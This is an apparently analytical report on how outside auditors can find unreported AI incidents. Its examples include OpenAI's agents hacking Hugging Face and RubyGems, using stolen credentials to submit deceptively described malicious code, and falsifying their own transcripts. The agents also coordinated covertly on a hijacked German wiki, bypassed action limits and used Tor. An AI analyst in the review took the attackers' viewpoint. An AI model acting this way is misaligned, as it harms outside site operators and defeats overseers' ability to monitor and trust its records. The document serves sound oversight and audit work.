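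The reviewers drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the reviewers could match only three of those to an author in their transcripts. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and concluded that the reviewers had roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

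In response, OpenAI invited the reviewers back and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers sampled another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

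The extra transcripts changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. In early August, both sides had been ready to publish a report based on about 285 transcripts, with a warning about gaps. That report would probably have missed the falsification.

An auditor could test completeness in much the same way, by sampling a record that the company did not select and checking how much of the sample appears in what the company handed over. But METR measured the completeness of the evidence about one known incident, not how many of its incidents OpenAI had reported. The message board was also an incomplete record of the agents' communication, because they communicated in other places too. OpenAI copied the board's contents only after agents had gained permissions that might have let them edit it, although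 the reviewers thought significant tampering unlikely.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The seven questions in the August review would not have led the reviewers to the incident.

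### AI models as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read, so the reviewers delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched the whole collection twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers did not have time to read and use much of the output from at least three of these searches.

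GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers asked another AI analyst to re-examine the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Those agents were part of the same attack, so their approval did not make the submission less malicious.

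Other mistakes were more ordinary. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. A later one found them in 96 transcripts but overlooked those of the agent that had founded the message board. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May had already found AI agents unreliable at such work. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying about the evidence, but it was not confident that it would have noticed.

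The AI-assisted work was easier to trust where the reviewers could check it against known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the reviewers used AI-written code to estimate the times. They tested the code by hiding about 139,000 known times and comparing its estimates with them, and the median error was about 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times as a further check. Judgments about whether an agent meant to deceive someone could not be checked this way, because there are no known answers to compare them with.

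Using another company's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but it could mean sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An openly released model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that, though it might analyze the transcripts less well.

The reviewers spent their $400,000 of computing on about a week of activity in one incident. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, raising their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute between the first visit and the last. METR thinks the review would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and the size of the transcripts supports this. An auditor that did not want to depend on the company for computing would need a large budget of its own.

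### METR's review of Anthropic's incidents

On 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Straits Times reports that the agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with its staff. These terms are considerably broader than those of the August review at OpenAI.

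Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in the same announcement. An early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had gained access to outside systems in January. Anthropic's first search missed the incident because the search left out a set of test sessions. Access to transcripts beyond the known incidents is valuable because a company's own search can miss cases like this. METR could draw its own sample, look for similar cases and estimate how many Anthropic had missed.

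There is no sign yet that it has done so. The first eight weeks ended in early November, and METR's list of publications from later that month has no report on these incidents. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits the August review of OpenAI. On 5 November METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that this was a separate project.

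### The pilot of embedded evaluation

While the Hugging Face review was under way, METR and Redwood were trying a different arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher embedded in the company to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two organisations announced this on 22 October.

According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. An OpenAI escort accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

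The pilot's publication terms were more restrictive than those for the Hugging Face review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The August report came out ten days after the reviewers' last day on site, while the pilot's summary took 72 days. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

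The evaluators tested the monitoring system by looking for ways an agent could avoid it. Finding one means that some incidents might escape detection, but it does not establish that any agent had used that method or how many real incidents the company missed.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI said these also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

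- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
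- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which the evaluators in the pilot could not do.

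Conversations with staff come with stricter rules. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Auditors need leads such as an engineer's account of a team that saw an incident and decided not to log it, but that engineer would have to be on the list or speak with OpenAI's knowledge. If OpenAI refused to confirm the account, Apollo could still report the refusal.

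These terms fall short of what METR proposed in October for alignment assessments. It wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including internal incidents, and ideally the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's agreed scope is narrower.

Two of the November assessments could still produce useful evidence about completeness. Apollo will test the claim, among others, that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which a single counterexample would refute. METR will search one training run for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. If METR counts both the failures OpenAI caught and those it missed, it could estimate OpenAI's detection rate for that run.

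Neither assessor's task includes comparing its findings with OpenAI's incident register or public disclosures, so an assessor that found unreported incidents might have no mandate to ask why OpenAI hadn't reported them. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which would include the disclosure framework it published in September.

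### Were the reviews independent?

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

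Some of the criticism comes from insiders, including Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face review and were recently dismissed by OpenAI. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees wary of talking to assessors.

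OpenAI answers that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. METR praised the company for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the August review "an excellent precedent".

OpenAI kept control of the August review, as critics say. It set the dates, agreed the questions and could cut the text. But when the reviewers found that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, OpenAI confirmed the gap and gave them about four times as many, and the new material made the incident look worse. OpenAI would have had little reason to do this if it had only wanted a favourable report. Still, if it had declined the last visit, the reviewers could have published a warning about the gaps but could not have compelled it to hand over the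 remaining transcripts.

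## How can an auditor find incidents that were never reported?

An auditor of incident reporting has to estimate how many incidents were never reported, whereas the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack measured how much evidence they had about one known incident. No single test can produce that estimate, because incidents can be lost at different steps between the event and the report.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
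|---|---|---|
| **Re-judging closed cases** | Cases that staff logged but wrongly judged not reportable | Anything nobody logged |
| **Searching raw logs** | Incidents that nobody noticed, or that someone noticed but never logged | Events that left no trace in those logs |
| **Matching company records with outside sources** | Incidents lost at any step, and reports that are late or leave something out | Incidents that no outsider could see |
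| **Confidential staff interviews** | Incidents that staff noticed but did not log, or that managers decided not to report | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| **Planting test events** | Weak monitoring and logging | Kinds of incident the auditor did not think of |

### Re-judging closed cases

An auditor can look for unreported incidents among the cases that a company's staff examined and closed as not reportable. Most companies with an incident register will have many of these. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that under OpenAI's disclosure framework, any employee can flag a case but technical staff decide whether to publish it, so the framework should produce a list of closed cases. The auditor draws a random sample of closed cases and judges each one against the written criteria. Mixing in some reported cases and hiding all the original decisions helps keep the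 reviewers from simply agreeing with the company.

If staff misjudged a share p of the closed cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no misjudged case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of cases were misjudged, an auditor who checks a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of finding at least one of them. If the auditor finds no mistakes in the 150 cases, the 95% upper limit on the share of misjudged cases is about 2%.

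Even 2% of a long list can be a lot of incidents. Suppose a company closed 5,000 cases and reported 30. If an auditor checked a sample of 150 closed cases and found no mistakes, that result would still be consistent with about 100 misjudged cases, in which case the company reported only 30 of the 130 reportable incidents in its own register. To bring the limit down to 10 misjudged cases, the auditor would have to check about 1,300 of the 5,000 and find no mistakes. If the auditor instead found three mistakes in the sample of 150, the best estimate would be 100 misjudged cases, with a 95% range from roughly 20 to 290.

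The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every misjudged case in the sample. If the auditor recognises only four in five, the chance of finding at least one in the first example falls from 95% to 91%.

An auditor cannot learn anything about unlogged events by drawing a larger sample from the log. A company could even get a better audit result by logging less. If its engineers log only obviously harmless oddities and quietly fix everything else, the auditor will find that nearly every closed case was closed correctly.

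### Searching the raw logs

To find unlogged incidents, the auditor has to look at records that the company kept for other purposes. In 2012, for example, inspectors from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, made a routine visit to the drug company Roche and learned of about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed for possible side effects. The reports came from a support programme for patients in the United States, and some dated back to 1997. They included 15,161 reports of deaths.

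The European Medicines Agency said at the time that nobody knew whether the medicines or the patients' illnesses had caused these deaths. It later concluded that the failings did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines concerned, but Roche could not have known this while the reports were unread. An auditor of an AI developer might look for similar evidence in customer support tickets, engineers' bug trackers and transcripts of tests run for other purposes.

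The transcripts are a much larger set than Roche's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI says it has to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company expects the review to take months and has notified more than a hundred organisations. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million, so few auditors could afford to repeat the review.

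Reading transcripts at random would not work because incidents are rare. If one transcript in a million contains an incident, an auditor would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of finding one. A more practical method is to run a targeted search, probably with AI models doing most of the reading, and then check a random sample of the transcripts that the search rejected. Even this method could still miss many incidents. Anthropic's review covered 481 million transcripts. If an auditor read 10,000 of the rejected ones and found no incidents, the 95% upper limit on the share containing incidents would be about 0.03%, or roughly 144,000 transcripts.

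To find more with the same effort, an auditor can start with a log of which outside websites the agents contacted. This log is far smaller than the full transcripts, and thousands of requests to an obscure site would stand out in it. The auditor can also test the search on incidents that the people who designed it don't know about. The auditor should also check that the logs are complete, for example by comparing the number of stored transcripts with the number of runs estimated from the company's computing bills. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in because it left out a set of test sessions, so better search terms would not have found it.

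*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that uses reasoning models to find unknown failures from the way users respond. Methods like this, designed for ordinary chatbots, may not work well for agents taking automated tests, because there is often no user to object.

A log search can also show when a company learned of an incident. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September. An auditor might have needed the raw logs to find the incident in the 54 days up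 to 12 August, but over the next 29 days could have found it in OpenAI's security records and asked why the agency had not been told.

### Comparing company reports with outside records

Victims, journalists, researchers and the police may hold records of an incident that the company did not report. Each may notice different incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency room in which staff most often identified new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also identified some. The auditor collects these accounts, compares them with the company's register and published reports, and asks about any incidents that are missing.

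Such comparisons can also expose a report that leaves out the most serious part of an incident. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but its early reports left out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

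An auditor who checked only whether the Cruise crash was reported would have missed that the report left out the dragging. Comparing the report with the taxi's video would have revealed the omission. For an AI agent, the equivalent check is to compare the published account with the full transcript and, preferably, the victim's server logs.

An easier test is to compare the date of each report with the date of the incident. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an "audit query" into Tesla after noticing that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to examine the cause and extent of the delays, whether the reports contained all the required data, and whether any earlier crashes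 were still unreported. It makes sense to ask about unreported incidents whenever many old reports arrive at once, because the fault that delayed them may have lost others.

### The German wiki

The most informative outside discovery of 2026 was a set of about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on DSE Wiki and related sites. DSE Wiki is a 25-year-old German-language programming site that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues documented the posts in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September.

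The agents had timed research questions to answer. Their developer had apparently meant them to read the web but not write on it, but they made their first successful edit to the wiki on 24 May. They used the wiki to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. Activity jumped on 16 June. When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting in "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

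OpenAI seems to have noticed the agents' edits while they were happening. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the edits stopped abruptly the next day, apart from brief activity in early July. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited. Neither OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack nor METR's, both published two months later, explicitly mentioned the wiki.

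According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said after the story came out that it had not disclosed the activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. If so, OpenAI detected the event and judged that it did not need to disclose it. An auditor reassessing a sample of closed cases could have found the event, but only if someone had logged it and the sample included it. An auditor with the wiki's public edit history could have asked OpenAI directly for its file on the event.

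It is less clear whether OpenAI judged wrongly, because it published no criteria for such cases until 16 September. In the Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as "in some ways closer to spam" than to hacking. But the agents bypassed a limit on their actions thousands of times on someone else's website. The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and the person who hosts the site told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

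Other researchers soon found more sites. One gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd usernames and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Others looked for identical strings of text, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. A high school teacher's chemistry wiki was among the sites they found, and agents had edited it nearly 30 times, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). The agents had also collected other people's exposed access keys and used them to query an FBI site of public crime statistics.

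Within a week of the first report, one investigator had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and Von Arx's group had counted 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Von Arx told the news agency, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### Who was running the agent?

An auditor can do little with an outside record without knowing which company's agent caused it. The wiki agents called themselves OpenAI agents, but anyone can type that. About 98.5% of nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The visits from OpenAI-linked addresses made it more likely that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI then confirmed that they were. Axios reported that volunteers could read what the agents had written on most of the sites they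 found afterwards, but had not traced it to any company.

A victim may know about an attack for months without knowing whom to ask about it. On 12 May the security team of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, announced that it was facing a "major malicious attack" involving hundreds of packages. Outsiders did not connect the attack to OpenAI until September. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises their evidence: many packages had "oai" in their names, author fields or email addresses, the code looked machine-written, and the files the packages fetched resembled those that the wiki agents sought. Willison, a software developer, found the last point the most convincing. According to NDTV, OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion only after others had reported it. An auditor who had compared RubyGems' announcement with OpenAI's network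 logs in May could probably have made the connection within days.

Even a large organisation finds this work hard. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems and found edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests that it attributes wholly or probably to OpenAI's agents. The foundation is concerned about how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity (Wikimedia Foundation, *Wykryto działania „zbuntowanych” agentów OpenAI w projektach Wikimediów*, 2026). It has also published a list of the edits (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). An auditor could check that list line by line against OpenAI's records, which is much harder to do with a newspaper report. The maintainer of a chemistry wiki is unlikely to produce a similar list.

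GovAI recommends that regulators require more reliable attribution of agents. Developers could do this by having their agents identify themselves to every site they visit, or by publishing the internet addresses their agents use. Both would help with ordinary traffic, but an agent that is breaking its rules might drop the label or go through someone else's servers. The researchers found that some of the wiki agents used Tor, an anonymity network. It would be harder for agents to avoid a record of outgoing traffic that the developer keeps where they cannot alter it. The auditor could then take the time and address of an outside event and search the record for the request that caused it.

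### Estimating what neither list contains

An auditor with two lists of incidents can estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a company's log contains 60 incidents, outsiders independently found 40, and 30 appear on both lists. The company had logged 30 of the 40 incidents that outsiders found, or 75%. If it logged 75% of all incidents, then its 60 must be 75% of the total:

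total ≈ 60 × 40 / 30 = 80

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 different incidents, so about 10 are known to neither.

A team led by the physician Kenneth Rosenman applied the method to workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan in 2006. They matched the official national survey with other records, such as workers' compensation claims, and found that the survey had missed 61% of them. When they added an estimate of cases missing from all the records, the figure rose to 68%.

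The estimate depends on the lists being independent, and for AI incidents they probably are not. The company and the press are both likely to notice a conspicuous attack, and both may overlook a quiet one. Suppose there are actually 130 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 80 quiet. The company logs 40 of the conspicuous ones and 20 of the quiet ones. Outsiders find 36 conspicuous ones and 4 quiet ones. If the two searches are independent within each group, the expected overlap is about 29 conspicuous incidents and 1 quiet one. The auditor therefore sees the same numbers as before (60, 40 and 30) and again estimates a total of 80, with 10 incidents on neither list, when 60 are actually missing from both.

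The auditor could reduce this error by estimating conspicuous and less noticeable incidents separately, though too few of the less noticeable ones may appear on more than one list to give a useful figure. The method cannot estimate the number of incidents that never leave the developer's servers, because they have no chance of appearing on an outside list.

The lists can also affect each other. If a company logs an incident because a journalist called, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, so the company's reporting looks more complete than it was. The auditor should therefore take a dated copy of the log before showing the company the outside list. Combining lists from different researchers who looked for wiki agents would cause a similar problem, because many of them searched for the same strings.

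Errors in matching usually push the estimate the other way. The OECD runs an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, which has at least two entries for the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, two years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face, although Von Arx and her colleagues think different agents were responsible. Matching by date would miss the first entry, and treating each entry as a separate incident might count the wiki incident twice.

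If the auditor in the example failed to recognise 5 of the 30 matches, the overlap would fall to 25 and the estimated total would rise to 96. The estimated number of incidents on neither list would roughly double, from about 10 to 21. With lists this short, it is worth publishing the matches along with the estimate, or at least having a second person check them.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public. Both numbers came from OpenAI, so they cannot be used to estimate how many incidents OpenAI itself had missed.

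### Interviewing staff

An auditor can interview employees, who may remember incidents that were never logged. Sometimes a single engineer is the only person who knows an incident happened. Interviews can also reveal cases that staff logged but a manager closed for a bad reason.

US audits of employers' injury records have included too few of these interviews. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to check the records of about 250 worksites a year, out of roughly 130,000 that it surveyed in high-hazard industries. In a 2009 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA's inspectors did not routinely interview workers. The interviews they did conduct often took place about two years after the injuries, and some inspectors said they rarely learned of an unrecorded injury this way. More than a third of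 the occupational health practitioners the GAO surveyed reported being pressured to give workers insufficient treatment so that the employer would not have to record an injury.

In such a case, an inspector who compared the injury register with the clinic's notes would have found nothing wrong, because both would have listed only minor treatment. The worker or the nurse could have explained what happened. A similar problem would arise at an AI developer if staff described an agent's escape as a "configuration error" in every document the auditor sees.

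The auditor should choose interviewees at random from a full list of relevant staff, and promise not to tell managers who said what. If one employee in twenty knows of an unlogged incident, 59 random interviews give a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them, though that person must still be willing to talk. Specific questions will probably work better than asking whether anyone has concealed an incident. An auditor might ask, "What was the last thing an agent did that surprised you?" and then look for the event in the incident register.

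An auditor under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo could not interview a random sample of staff, because OpenAI approves the list of employees who may talk to the assessors.

### Planting test events

An auditor can measure detection directly by staging events that should trigger a report and checking whether they do. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, according to a leak to ABC News. An auditor could not have found that figure in the airports' own records, because screeners could not record items they had missed.

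At an AI developer, the auditor could plant a fake transcript of an agent breaking its rules, or direct a real agent to break a harmless rule in a sealed environment. The auditor could also email the company's public address about strange traffic from one of its agents, to test whether complaints from outsiders reach the incident team. The auditor would then check which events the monitors caught, which of those someone logged, and how staff classified them. If the monitors caught 40 of 50 planted events, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% range of about 67% to 89%.

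That rate applies only to events like the planted ones. If the auditor plants 50 crude attempts to steal passwords, the result is little evidence of whether monitors would notice 1,200 agents leaving notes for one another. The auditor can get ideas for more realistic tests from past incidents and from evaluators such as METR and Redwood, who looked for ways around OpenAI's monitoring in their pilot. The people who run the monitoring should not know when the test will take place, but at least one other person at the company should, so that a planted event isn't reported to the government as a real one.

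### Keeping the evidence

All these tests except planted events depend on records or memories that may disappear before the auditor arrives. Some of the wiki's deleted pages can no longer be recovered because the site did not save very short edits. The surviving pages show only what the agents wrote in public, while their reasoning remains in OpenAI's files.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep logs of the agent's activity and reasoning, documentation of the system, and details of the tools the agent used for investigators. To audit reporting, an auditor also needs a record of the company's decisions, including why each case was closed and who closed it. Because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own transcripts, at least one copy of the logs should be stored where agents have no write access.

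Recent cases suggest that developers should keep these records for more than 90 days. Outsiders took four months to connect the RubyGems attack to OpenAI. Anthropic didn't discover a January break-in until September, and the oldest of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September dated from the previous October. A company that deleted its transcripts after 90 days might have lost the evidence in all three examples. Even twelve months would be too short for a yearly audit, such as the one Illinois will require, because the company would start deleting the earliest records before the auditor had finished.

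Storing data costs much less than searching it. Amazon's cheapest archive storage has long had a list price of about a tenth of a cent per gigabyte a month. At that price, keeping 50 petabytes would cost roughly $50,000 a month, excluding retrieval charges. OpenAI says it spends ten times that amount every day reviewing such data.

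## Who should hold the audit mandate?

Most ways of finding unreported incidents require access to the developer's records or employees. An auditor's ability to find these incidents therefore depends on its audit mandate, which is the legal or contractual basis for its work, along with its scope and powers. Five kinds of body could plausibly hold the mandate, and an industry-run body is a sixth, weaker option.

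| | Power over records and staff | Technical skill | Capacity | Freedom from the company | Freedom from political pressure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm hired by the developer** | Only what the contract gives | Varies | Grows with demand | Weak | Strong | Fast |
| **Nonprofit with its own funding** | Only what the company agrees to | High | Small | Moderate, because it needs to be invited back | Strong | Fast |
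| **Private auditors licensed and supervised by the state** | Strong, if the law grants access | Mixed at first | Grows with demand | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Government regulator or AI institute** | Strong for a regulator; most institutes rely on agreements | Hard to recruit | Needs hundreds of staff | Strong, with some risk of capture | Weak | Slow to set up |
| **Standing investigation board** | Strong | High, if it can hire outside experts | A limited number of cases | Strong | Moderate | Weeks for basic facts, years for causes |
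| **Industry-run body** | Only what members agree to | High | Small | Weak | Strong | Fast |

### Power to demand records

In the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of several incidents involving its models. OpenAI replied on 31 August but did not provide them. According to a follow-up letter from Casar's office, the company instead pointed to material that included its own blog post and the review by METR and Redwood. Casar could only ask again, because a single member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over documents.

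OpenAI used that review as part of its answer to Congress, though it had itself limited what the review could examine. In a letter of 9 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), the senator complained, citing the New York Times, that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit".

A nonprofit with its own money still has this problem. METR, for example, needs developers to keep giving it access. Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to the news outlet CalMatters.

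The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate transport accidents without being invited. Its statute, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *National Transportation Safety Board*, lets it require witnesses and evidence "by subpoena or otherwise".

Officials with legal powers took an interest in the Hugging Face attack. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve evidence, 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry, and a Republican senator began another, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. But prosecutors and senators do not normally employ people who can interpret thousands of agent transcripts, and the evaluators who can do so have no power to demand the transcripts.

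### The case for self-policing

President Trump called the standards in the White House Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A serious argument for self-policing is that developers understand their own systems best and can change a procedure overnight, while a legislature may take years. Staff may also be more candid when a report can't lead to a fine. In 2026 companies published far more about their incidents than any law required.

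Self-policing is also ahead on timing, since the Accord's signatories are due to hire external auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audits. They will also aim to have an independent board committee at each company review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

However, the external auditors' stated task is to "monitor model safety", which an auditor could do well without asking whether the company had reported its incidents. The Accord also sets no penalty for a company that refuses to answer that question. Companies cannot always be relied on to disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, said nothing publicly about its agents' use of the German wiki until Reuters reported it.

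Some of the companies also want binding rules. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to make independent safety testing mandatory for the most powerful models (Quartz, 2026). In September, OpenAI asked for national rules that would require written notice when a model circumvents security controls.

An industry-run body could draw on companies' knowledge without leaving each one to check itself. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members already share some information about threats. But the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is mainly about getting useful warnings to the right people quickly, which is a different job from auditing. If the Forum conducted audits, its members would be judging competitors who would later judge them. They might go easy on one another, or use an audit to embarrass a rival. The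 nuclear industry has run its own inspections for decades, but under conditions that AI developers may not share.

### Public or private auditors?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine US and European oversight systems to look for a general rule about when governments should do audits themselves. The systems cover aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids.

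The study scored each industry on how uncertain and severe its risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, how sensitive the evidence is, and how far a few companies dominate the market. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where there are many products or firms to check and methods are more standard.

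From this they derive three steps:

1. **Ask how critical the audit is.** If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or the evidence is sensitive or expensive to check, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standard.
2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** A large number of audits that do not need sensitive information favours private firms. Rare skills favour whoever already has them or can build them most cheaply.
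3. **Choose the auditor whose strengths fit the answers.**

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in tests of advanced AI that concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. They would leave most audits of governance and security to a private market under public oversight.

An audit of incident reporting falls partly into each group. Checking a sample of closed cases against a written policy is an ordinary governance audit, and a competent private firm could do it. Searching raw transcripts is harder. The methods are new, the search can cost millions of dollars, and the transcripts may contain working attacks on other companies' software. By the three-step logic, a public body should do that part or appoint the people who do. There are only a few frontier developers, so there would be few audits, which weakens the usual efficiency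 argument for private firms.

The nine cases support this conclusion only modestly. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how industries divide the work without measuring how well each arrangement performs. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Aviation shows that a public agency can hold the mandate on paper while depending on the company's judgement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people.

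### Assurance levels and an overseer of auditors

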